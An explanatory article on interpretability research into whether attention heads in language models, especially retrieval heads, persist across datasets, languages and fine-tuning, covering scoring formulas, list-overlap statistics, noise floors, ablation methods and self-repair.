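# Whether attention heads keep their roles across datasets, languages and fine-tuning in language models

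## What is an attention head, and what would it mean for one to persist?

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It carries information from earlier parts of a text to the position the model is working on. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, often trace one ability to a handful of them, usually by testing one model on one set of texts. A head persists if it still plays the same role on other texts, in other languages or after further training.

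### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, a much-studied open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each attention block in Llama 2 7B contains 32 heads, so the model has 1,024 in all. The heads in a layer work in parallel and move information between token positions, while the feed-forward block works on each position separately.

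Both blocks compute an update and add it to the vector they receive rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the running sum, called the residual stream, as a communication channel through which a head in layer 20, for example, can read what a head in layer 3 added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

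Because the final vector is a sum, the scores are a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this sum with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token. This makes it reasonable to talk about a single head's contribution, though a head's term captures only its direct effect. A head can also affect the scores by changing what later heads read.

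### One head's computation

The formula goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at position $i$. Each head has four matrices of its own, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which stay fixed once training ends. Three of them turn the long vectors into short ones, called queries, keys and values (128 numbers each in Llama 2 7B):

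$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

The head multiplies the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including that one. It turns the results into weights, mixes the values in those proportions, and uses $W_O$ to write the mixture back at full length:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

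Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Vaswani and colleagues divide each dot product by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of entries in the query, because they suspected that very large scores make softmax's gradients too small for training to make much progress. Without this division, longer vectors tend to produce larger scores, since the dot product has variance $d_h$ if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

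Elhage and colleagues describe some heads in a one-layer model that partly specialise in completing names the tokenizer has split. Tokenizers usually store a name together with the space before it, so " Ralph" is one token. Right after an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the same name splits into "R" and "alph". Suppose " Ralph" appeared earlier and the text has just reached a new "R". With invented numbers, say the scaled score is 4 for " Ralph" and 0 for each of three other tokens. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6, " Ralph" gets a weight of 54.6/57.6, or 0.95, and the others get about 0.02 each. The mixture is therefore almost entirely the value vector of " Ralph", and $W_O$ turns it into an update that copies the name by raising the score of "alph".

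The query and key matrices determine where the head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are completely separable. This matters for persistence because someone could alter $W_V$ and $W_O$ in the Ralph head so that it pushed the model away from "alph", without changing its attention weights.

### Retrieval heads

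Some heads copy over very long distances. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. One needle says that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. They placed the needles at ten depths in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

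Suppose a model is answering a question using a sentence hidden in a long text. As it writes "sandwich" in its answer, a few heads put their largest attention weight on "sandwich" in the hidden sentence, which may be tens of thousands of tokens back. Wu and colleagues called these retrieval heads and scored every head by how often it did this. Only about 3 to 6 percent of heads passed their threshold. In Llama 2 7B, head 19 in layer 16 was one of the heads that did this regardless of the surrounding text.

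Attending to a word does not prove that a head helps to produce it, but disabling the head can test whether it does. In a version of Llama 2 7B with its context extended to 80,000 tokens, accuracy was 63.6 percent with the top 20 retrieval heads disabled and 94.7 percent with 20 random heads disabled. The model still wrote fluent English without the retrieval heads.

Engineers and researchers reuse lists of such heads, so it matters how long a list stays valid. A model that reads a long text keeps the keys and values of every earlier token in memory, and for Llama 2 7B at 100,000 tokens this cache takes more than 50 gigabytes. Wu and colleagues suggest pruning it for the heads that do no retrieval, which are the great majority. But if the list comes from a base model and fine-tuning has since moved retrieval to a head that isn't on it, pruning deletes the entries that head needs. Search researchers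 use the lists too, ranking documents by how much attention retrieval heads give them. The lists also support claims about how models work. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared models trained from different random starts, and they warn against trusting such claims in safety-critical settings until someone has shown that the claims are stable.

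### Kinds of further training

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of what happens next because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released checkpoints from every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the one after it used 50 or 100 billion more, depending on model size, to extend the usable context to about 65,000 tokens. Both later stages are continued pretraining, in which the model still mainly learns to predict the next token, but on a different selection of text.

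Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample requests, followed by preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or a second model grades them, and training makes the well-graded ones more likely. The Olmo team also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without the other stages. Comparing the model before and after this training is useful for studying heads because most released assistants have been through several stages, and a before-and-after comparison of those assistants cannot show which stage changed a head.

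Task fine-tuning is narrower: more training on one job, such as arithmetic. In full fine-tuning every weight may move. *Low-rank* fine-tuning, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them,

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The frozen weights do not mean frozen heads. A correction to $W_Q$ changes where a head reads just as a direct edit would, and even a head with no correction of its own receives different input once earlier layers have changed.

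*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 percent of weights unchanged, to within a tolerance of 0.00001, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The paper counts preference methods as reinforcement learning, though most people group them with supervised fine-tuning as instruction tuning. The result makes it somewhat more likely that heads persist after reinforcement learning, but it is weak evidence about any particular head, because the changed weights are scattered across nearly all the matrices and not confined to a few layers or kinds of matrix.

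### What "layer 16, head 19" refers to

Saying that a head has persisted requires first finding it in the second model. Matching heads by layer and head number, the usual label, works for some pairs of models but is meaningless for others.

The model adds up the outputs of the heads in a layer, so their order doesn't matter. Li and Shen (2026) show in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that shuffling the heads of a layer, while keeping each head's four matrices together, leaves the function the model computes unchanged. A layer of 32 heads therefore has 32!, or roughly $2.6 \times 10^{35}$, equivalent numberings. The random values in the matrices before pretraining determine which slot ends up with which job, so "head 19" on its own carries no information. A layer's number does carry information, because layers run in sequence and can't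 be freely shuffled. Layer 16 is halfway up any 32-layer model.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights in place and doesn't reorder its heads, so head 19 of layer 16 in a fine-tuned model started as head 19 of layer 16 in its base model. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether this numbering survives in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They paired the units of two models by similarity and checked whether unit 1 matched unit 1, unit 2 matched unit 2 and so on. Llemma, a mathematics model that inherits its weights from Llama 2 7B, still lined up with it after another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of what Llama 2 had received. The p-value was too small for the software to represent. Models trained from independent random starts showed no alignment, even two that shared an architecture and a training set. The main tests used feed-forward units, but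 the argument carries over to heads, which can also be reordered without changing the model's output.

Researchers have to match the heads of separately trained models before comparing them. In *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, Verma and Elbayad (2024) correlate the activations of every possible pair of heads in a layer, one from each model, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Even when one model is derived from another, a layer's number can change. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, so Zhu and colleagues had to work out which layers corresponded.

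### Three senses of persistence

Heads that share a label come from the same original head, but they may not behave the same way. "The head persists" can therefore mean that it *still scores highly* on a measure such as the retrieval score. It can also mean that the head is *still necessary*, so that disabling it lowers performance. Or it can mean that the head *still performs the same function*, reading the same kind of information and writing it in a form that has the same effect on the rest of the model. Scoring a head only requires running the model and recording its attention weights, while testing necessity or function requires intervening in the model as it runs.

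Here is an invented case in which the answers differ. A base model finds names in contracts with the help of two heads, H and G. Both have a retrieval score of 0.6, and disabling either one drops accuracy from 95 to 70 percent. A law firm then fine-tunes the model on its own contracts, and both heads still score 0.6.

Disabling H now lowers the score by only one point, because a third head has learned to copy the same names. H still does what it did before, but the model no longer depends on it. Something similar can happen without fine-tuning. Bali and colleagues mention "backup" circuitry in transformers that comes into use only when the primary circuit fails, so a small drop does not show that a head was idle.

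Disabling G still causes a 25-point drop. G still attends to the name, but instead of writing the name, it now writes a signal about the name's position in the contract, which a head in a later layer uses to fetch the name. G has kept its score and importance, but its job has changed. A researcher who looked only at scores would report no change in either head.

The distinction matters for the claim that prompted much of this work. In the preprint of the retrieval-head paper, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote that a model derived from a base model "uses the same retrieval heads". Their evidence was that the heads' scores closely matched in the two models. Retrieval got worse when they disabled high-scoring heads in several derived models, including the 80,000-token Llama, so those heads were necessary there. They did not report the same test on the original Llama 2 7B, so their results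 don't show whether the heads became more or less important in the derived model.

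## How are heads scored, and how are two lists of heads compared?

A researcher checks whether heads have kept their scores by giving every head in each model a number and measuring how well the two sets of numbers agree. The choices made at each step can change the answer a great deal. In one comparison below, two lists of heads from the same model overlap by 25 or 50 percent, depending only on the lists' length.

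### The copy score

In Wu and colleagues' needle tests, a head copies a token if its largest attention weight is on that token in the needle at the moment the model writes it. If $N$ is the set of needle tokens and $C_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, the retrieval score is

$$\text{copy}_h = \frac{|C_h \cap N|}{|N|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues used three needles, each with its own question and background text, and checked by hand that the model could not answer the questions from memory. They tested each needle at 20 text lengths and 10 depths, about 600 tests per model, and averaged each head's scores.

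The score counts only a head's largest attention weight. Many heads attend heavily to the first token of a text, which carries little information. If a head puts 0.45 of its attention there and 0.40 on "sandwich" in the needle, the 0.40 doesn't count towards its score, although the head may be carrying the word to the output.

The score also depends on how the model phrases its answer. Suppose a base model repeats a 20-token needle in full, while its instruction-tuned version repeats only the ten tokens that matter. No head in the tuned model can then score above 0.5, even if every head attends as it did before.

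A more basic limit is that the score counts only literal copying. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (Zhao, Yin and Durrett, 2025) includes a task in which the model reads several documents and cites the numbers of those that support a statement. The answer might be "[3]", so a head that finds the supporting sentence has nothing to copy from it. For this task, the paper adds an "insight" score, which gives a head 1 on an example if it retrieves at least one token from the supporting text and 0 otherwise.

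Translation causes the same difficulty. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, hid needles in one language and had the model answer in another. They used a second language model to match each output token to the needle tokens it translates, and credited a head for attending to those tokens. The matching also introduces errors. A human annotator who checked English needles with Chinese answers found that about a third of the credited matches were wrong.

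### The query-focused score

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the copying requirement. They measure how much attention goes from the question to the passage that contains the answer. Let $q$ be the positions of the question's tokens, $D$ the positions of the relevant passage's tokens, and $a_{ij}$ the head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. For one question, the score is

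$$Q_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in D} a_{ij}$$

If a question has three tokens, and they send 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 of their attention to the passage, the head scores 0.3. Its final score is the average over many questions. Someone has to label the relevant passage, but the model doesn't have to answer the question, so a change in its answering style cannot affect the score directly. The method also works on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues used 70 from LongMemEval, a test of how well chat assistants remember long conversations.

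The new score identified important heads that the copy score had missed, even for the needle test. In Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the top 32 query-focused heads almost eliminated needle retrieval, while disabling the top 32 copying heads did much less damage. Since the two lists came from different data as well as different scores, Zhang and colleagues also applied the query-focused score to needle tests. They used 16 heads from each list to rank search results. On needle tests, switching from the copy score to the query-focused score raised ranking quality from 43.4 to 46.8. Applying the query-focused score to natural questions instead raised it to 47.5, so most of the improvement came from the score.

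The formula sums attention over a whole passage, which favors long passages. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the text scores 0.1 whenever the relevant passage makes up a tenth of the text. The score also leaves out what the head does once the model starts to answer.

### Subtracting attention that doesn't depend on the question

A head that always attends to digits will score well if the needle is a secret number, whatever the question is. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) introduced a correction for this kind of bias in ranking search results, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, used it to score heads. They run the model twice on the same text, once with the real question and once with "N/A" in its place, and subtract the second score from the first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader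 Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, use the same calibrated score. Over $m$ examples it is

$$s_h = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x=1}^{m} \left( Q_h(x) - Q_h^{\varnothing}(x) \right)$$

where $Q_h^{\varnothing}$ is the query-focused score with the uninformative question.

Suppose the digit head sends 0.30 of its attention to the needle with the real question and 0.28 with "N/A", while another head sends 0.20 and 0.01. The digit head ranks first on the raw score, but after the subtraction it scores 0.02 and the other head scores 0.19. A calibrated score is negative if a head attends to the evidence more with "N/A" than with the real question. Li and colleagues tried other wordings for the empty question and found that the rankings hardly changed.

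The correction can remove too much. A needle is usually unrelated to the text around it, so a head might attend to it simply because it is out of place. Such a head would also attend to the needle under "N/A" and would lose most of its score, even if the model relied on that head to find the answer.

All three scores depend only on where a head attends, so the change in head G in the law-firm example would not affect any of them.

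### Comparing the scores of all heads

Let $a_h$ and $b_h$ be the scores of head $h$ in two models, or in one model on two datasets. The Pearson correlation, which Wu and colleagues used, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_h (a_h - \bar a)(b_h - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_h (a_h - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h (b_h - \bar b)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages over all heads. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 if they have no linear relationship. Wang and colleagues use the Spearman correlation, which replaces each score with its rank before applying the same formula. Zhao and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is the Pearson formula without the subtraction of the averages:

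$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_h a_h b_h}{\sqrt{\sum_h a_h^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_h b_h^2}}$$

All three ignore overall scale. If fine-tuning halved every head's score, each measure would still be exactly 1.

Heads that score zero are a bigger problem. In Wu and colleagues' models, 45 to 73 percent of heads had a copy score of exactly zero, and another 25 to 52 percent scored no more than 0.1. In an extreme invented case, 974 of 1,024 heads score zero in both models. The other 50 score between 0.2 and 0.8 in each model, but at random, so a head's score in one model doesn't predict its score in the other. The Pearson correlation over all 1,024 heads is still about 0.89, because it mostly reflects the gap between the 50 active heads and the rest. The Spearman correlation is above 0.99. Over the 50 active heads alone, both would be close to 0.

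Wu and colleagues reported Pearson correlations above 0.8 between the head scores of base models and those of the models derived from them. This is good evidence that mostly the same heads are active in both, but much weaker evidence that both have the same strongest head.

Calibrated scores are rarely exactly zero, and with them the Spearman correlation can instead understate how well two lists agree. It gives the order of several hundred heads with scores near zero the same weight as the order of the top 50. If small random differences reshuffle the weak heads, the correlation falls even when the strong heads keep their ranks.

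Cosine similarity can also be high for unrelated scores if the scores are never negative. If all 1,024 heads had random scores between 0.2 and 0.8 in both models, the Pearson correlation would be about 0 and the cosine similarity about 0.89. High values are hard to interpret without a baseline, though low ones are informative. When Zhao and colleagues compared their insight score with the copy score on the citation task, the cosine similarity was 0.08 in Llama 3 8B, so the heads that found the supporting text were almost entirely different from those that copied the document number.

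### Comparing two lists

The alternative is to keep only the highest-scoring heads from each model and count how many appear on both lists. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads and each list contains the top 5 percent, which is 51 heads. If 38 heads are on both lists, the overlap is 38/51, or about 75 percent.

Random lists would share a few heads too. Each of the 51 heads on the first list has a 51 in 1,024 chance of being on a random second list, so the expected number in common is

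$$\frac{51 \times 51}{1024} \approx 2.5$$

The standard deviation is about 1.5, so even seven shared heads would be unusual, and 38 is far too many to attribute to chance. But this baseline is a little too low, because retrieval heads are rare in the early layers. If both lists were drawn from the same 512 heads, they would share about five by chance.

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared heads by the number of heads on either list. Here 51 + 51 − 38 = 64 heads are on at least one list, so the Jaccard similarity is 38/64, or 0.59. For lists of equal length, an overlap of $o$ gives a Jaccard similarity of $o/(2-o)$, which is lower than $o$ unless the lists are identical or have nothing in common. Mistaking a Jaccard similarity for an overlap therefore makes the lists seem to agree less than they do. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares the copy score with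 a simpler one, based on whether a head's largest weight at the answer position falls on the needle. The resulting lists have a Jaccard similarity of 0.22 in a Qwen model and 0.47 in an OLMo model, equivalent to overlaps of 36 and 64 percent.

Recall, the share of one list that also appears on the other, suits lists of different lengths. Its value depends on which list is the denominator. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, a version of Mistral 7B trained on real data had 91 scoring heads and a version trained on synthetic data had 496. The longer list contained 79 percent of the shorter one, while the shorter list contained only 15 percent of the longer one. The lists shared about 72 heads, so their Jaccard similarity was about 0.14. The 79 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because a random list of 496 of the model's 1,024 heads would contain, on average, 48 percent of any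 other list.

Even when two lists are the same length, their overlap depends on that length. Patel and colleagues ranked the 784 heads of Qwen2.5 7B twice, once by ordinary retrieval in English and once by their cross-language score with English as the output language. The table gives their counts of shared heads, and the other columns are calculated from those counts.

| Heads on each list | Shared heads | Overlap | Jaccard similarity | Shared by chance |
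|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 10 | 40% | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 26 | 52% | 0.35 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 63 | 63% | 0.46 | 12.8 |

The two jobs seem to use different heads when we compare the top 15, but mostly the same heads when we compare the top 100. Some of this rise in overlap comes from the longer lists, since the overlap must reach 100 percent once they include every head. But the overlap at 100 is still about five times what chance would give, so list length doesn't fully explain the rise. Most likely, the two jobs share a pool of heads but rely most on different heads within it.

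Overlap also rises with list length when Zhang and colleagues compare copying heads with query-focused heads in Llama 3.1 8B. The two lists share 8 of their top 32 heads (25 percent) and 32 of their top 64 (50 percent). When lists are very short, the overlap is sensitive to single heads. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) compares lists of only eight heads in Llama 3.1 8B, so one head changes the overlap by 12.5 percentage points. The top eight heads on that paper's own score include three of the top eight query-focused heads and none of the top eight copying heads.

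### Where to draw the line

Many papers call a head a retrieval head if its score passes a cut-off, rather than fixing the length of the list. The cut-offs vary widely. Wu and colleagues set theirs at 0.1, which only a few percent of heads passed. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) uses 0.5. Patel and colleagues use 0.01, although they attribute that figure to Wu and colleagues. At 0.01, 203 of the 784 heads in Qwen2.5 7B, or 26 percent, counted as retrieval heads in at least one of five languages.

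Zhao and colleagues list every head with a positive score. One of their fine-tuned Llama models had 129 such heads, about 13 percent of the total. They scored heads on a tenth of each dataset, or about 40 examples for two of their three tasks, and one copied token in one example is enough to put a head on the list. More examples can therefore add heads to the list but never remove them, so lists from samples of different sizes are not comparable. This is presumably part of why Zhao and colleagues also report cosine similarity, which takes the strength of the scores into account.

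Selecting heads by a score cut-off and selecting a fixed share of top-scoring heads can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. If fine-tuning halves every score, the top 5 percent contains the same heads as before, so the overlap is 100 percent. With a cut-off of 0.1, however, every head that used to score between 0.1 and 0.2 drops off the list. The cut-off list therefore reflects the weaker copying, while a top-5-percent list always contains 51 of 1,024 heads, even in a model that cannot retrieve anything. But with a cut-off, a tiny change in score can also add or remove a head, so one that falls from 0.11 to 0.09 no longer counts as a retrieval head.

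The length of the test texts also matters. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* counts between 81 and 95 retrieval heads in the same OLMo model at a cut-off of 0.1, depending on the set of texts. When Li and colleagues scored heads on texts of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, the two top-5-percent lists for text needles shared an average of 71 percent of their heads across six models. A researcher who tested a base model on short texts and its long-context version on long ones could mistake the difference between the lists for an effect of training.

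### The noise floor

Suppose the lists for a base model and its fine-tuned version share 38 of 51 heads. Some or all of the other 13 may differ because of noise rather than training. Scores are averages over a limited number of examples, and heads near the bottom of the list score almost the same as heads just below it, so new examples would reorder them even if the model hadn't changed. Scoring one model on two separate samples of the same data shows how much the lists differ from noise alone. This difference is the noise floor, and no other comparison should be expected to show more overlap than this one.

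If the two samples share 40 of 51 heads, an overlap of 38 is about as high as it could be, and there is no sign that training changed anything. If they share 50, training probably moved about a dozen heads. Readers can't tell which conclusion a 75 percent overlap supports unless the paper reports the noise floor.

Noise floors vary a lot in practice. Zhang and colleagues drew three separate samples of 128 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and listed the top 64 heads for each. Across the two models they tested, any two lists for the same model shared 50 to 57 heads, or 78 to 89 percent. All three lists worked about equally well for ranking search results, with quality scores within 0.3 points of each other in each model. The heads that appeared in only some of the lists were probably close substitutes for one another. With this score and sample size, an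 overlap of 80 percent between a base model and its fine-tuned version would not be evidence of change.

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) got much steadier lists. They scored heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, by their attention to the part of an image that a question was about. Two random halves of their data, of 200 image strips each, shared 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. They then changed one choice at a time. Switching from comic panels to photographs left a median of 84 heads in place, rephrasing the question left 55, and changing which tokens they read the attention from (the question, the last token of the prompt or the answer) left 49. These are 86, 56 and 50 percent of the overlap between the two halves, which is the possible maximum. With so little noise, even the drop to 84 is a real effect of the images.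 It is still much smaller than the effect of reading attention from different tokens, which is a change in the scoring rather than in the model or the data.

More examples reduce the noise, but the number needed depends on the dataset. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) picks the top eight heads in a single layer and tests how many examples are needed to get the same eight as with the full data. It took 100 examples on 2Wiki and 250 on MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

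The number of tests can overstate the amount of independent data. Wu and colleagues report that their scores settle after a few samples, but their 600 tests contain only three needle sentences, each repeated at 200 combinations of length and depth. A random split of those tests would put all three needles in both halves, so the two lists of heads would agree even if the heads were specific to those sentences. A fairer check compares scores from some needles with scores from others. Wang and colleagues had only three combinations of video and secret number for their audio and video tests, so they repeated the analysis with each one left out. The scores for spoken and displayed numbers stayed closely correlated, but Wang and colleagues describe the resulting range as a measure of sensitivity to the test material, not as a confidence interval.

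## How can one test that a head still does the same job?

Researchers test whether a model uses a head's output by changing that output while the model runs and measuring the effect on the answer. They can disable the head, or replace its output with one from another run to see what information the head carries.

### High attention without an effect

A head can put 95 percent of its attention on the right word and still contribute nothing. Its value and output matrices may turn the word into a tiny update, or later layers may not use the update. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found such a head in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables rather than text. Two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, but disabling one had a large effect and disabling the other had almost none.

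Important heads can also have attention patterns that are hard to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that disabled each of the 48 heads in a small translation model. Disabling any of 17 heads made the translations substantially worse, and these were not always the heads with the most readable patterns.

### Ways to disable a head

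Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. This is simple, but it also removes any constant part of the output, which later layers may need. For example, if a head adds 5 to one entry of the residual stream on every input and later layers depend on that 5, zeroing the head breaks the model even though the head carries no information about the text. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many texts, which keeps the 5 and removes only what varies between texts. Resample ablation uses the head's output on a different text, which also keeps the 5.

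The choice between mean and zero ablation affects what the experiment tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, discuss sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary". If the averages come from similar sentences with other names, mean ablation removes the information about which name comes next but keeps the information that a name comes next. Zero ablation removes both kinds of information.

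Sometimes the choice of ablation method makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that is given sums with answers one too high and learns to add the extra one. Ablating the responsible heads made the model stop adding the extra one and get every ordinary sum right, whether the method was zero ablation, mean ablation or a third one tailored to each example.

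A researcher can also leave the head running and use attention masking to stop it from attending to certain tokens, by adding a large negative number to their scores before the softmax. This tests whether the model needs the information the head takes from one passage, rather than everything the head does. But the attention weights still have to add up to 1, so the head's attention moves to other tokens, and the head may copy misleading information from them.

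### Comparing with random heads

Disabling 50 heads may hurt a model whichever 50 they are. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the heads they are testing with random ones in their audio and video experiments. They zero the outputs of the retrieval heads and record the score $t$. Then they zero the same number of other heads in each layer, repeat this for three random draws and average the scores to get $\bar r$. The additional drop is

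$$E = \bar r - t$$

In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, accuracy at reporting a spoken number was 98.3 percent with every head working, 96.9 percent with random heads disabled and 0 percent with the retrieval heads disabled, so $E$ is 96.9 points.

Matching by layer matters because retrieval heads cluster in the middle and later-middle layers. Random heads from the whole model would include more early ones, so the comparison would partly measure differences between layers. Wang and colleagues also run the ablations on examples they did not use to select the heads. Otherwise, heads that happened to score well on a few examples could look more important than they are.

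One can test persistence by measuring $E$ for the same heads before and after fine-tuning. The two values are comparable only if both models can do the task, because $E$ can't exceed $\bar r$. If fine-tuning lowers the model's accuracy from 95 to 40 percent for reasons unrelated to these heads, $E$ can be at most about 40, even if the model relies on the heads as much as before.

### How many random sets?

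A single random set of heads can be a very poor control. Kadir and Sonntag took the top 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B under each of their 12 scoring methods and tested them in two ways. First, they masked the heads' attention to the image and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell, minus the fall when the image was unrelated to the question. Second, they steered the heads by forcing them to attend to one region of the image, and measured how far the answer moved towards what was there.

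Masking clearly separated important heads from random ones. The two best sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, which were 17 and 19 standard deviations above the near-zero average of 250 layer-matched random sets. The 100 heads that attended most to the image scored −0.002, so the task did not depend on them. Masking the second of the two best sets only while the model processed the question and answer options did as much damage as masking it everywhere, while masking it only at the last token did no damage.

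Under steering, by contrast, no selected set did better than its random counterparts by more than chance would explain, and single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84. The set that scored 0.126 under masking scored 0.148 under steering, against an average of 0.147 for its random sets. An earlier study had used steering to validate one of the 12 scoring methods, but with only one random set for comparison, so the result could have strongly favored or counted against the selected heads by luck. Kadir and Sonntag used the same steering strength as that study, and a pilot at a lower strength suggests that some selected sets do stand out from random sets at that strength.

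They rank each selected set among its random sets. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

The lowest possible $p$ is 0.5 with one random set and 0.048 with 20. By this formula, Wang and colleagues' three draws could not give a value below 0.25. This limit matters little when random ablation lowers the score by 1.4 points and targeted ablation lowers it by 98.3, but it would matter if the difference were five points.

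Comparing heads with random sets, even many of them, can't show that the heads are specific to a task, because some heads matter for almost everything. Kadir and Sonntag therefore also masked sets whose removal they expected to do general damage, such as whole layers. These scored at most 0.025. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used other tasks as the control. They looked for circuits in five models on six tasks. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. Disabling a task's circuit usually did more damage than disabling random components. But under one of their two methods for finding circuits, it lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit did. Under the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. Much of the overlap between tasks came from feed-forward blocks, so this is weaker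 evidence about attention heads than about circuits.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Backup heads can hide much of the damage from an ablation. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has three heads that copy the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. These scores are logits, which the model converts to probabilities. Disabling all three heads changed the margin by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Disabling the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

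In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They disabled one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a player is known for. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before, and some feed-forward blocks that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

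Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads. A head's direct effect, $DE$, is the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later layers. If no later component responded to the ablation, the logit would fall by exactly this amount, so

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

If a head contributes 0.5 and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

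Part of this comes from rescaling rather than from backup heads. Before computing the logits, the model rescales its final vector to a standard size. Removing a useful head usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They examined one head in Pythia 160M, a small open research model, on the tokens where it contributed most. Zero ablation shortened the vector on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75 percent and resample ablation on 90.66 percent. They advise avoiding zero ablation or keeping the scaling factor fixed.

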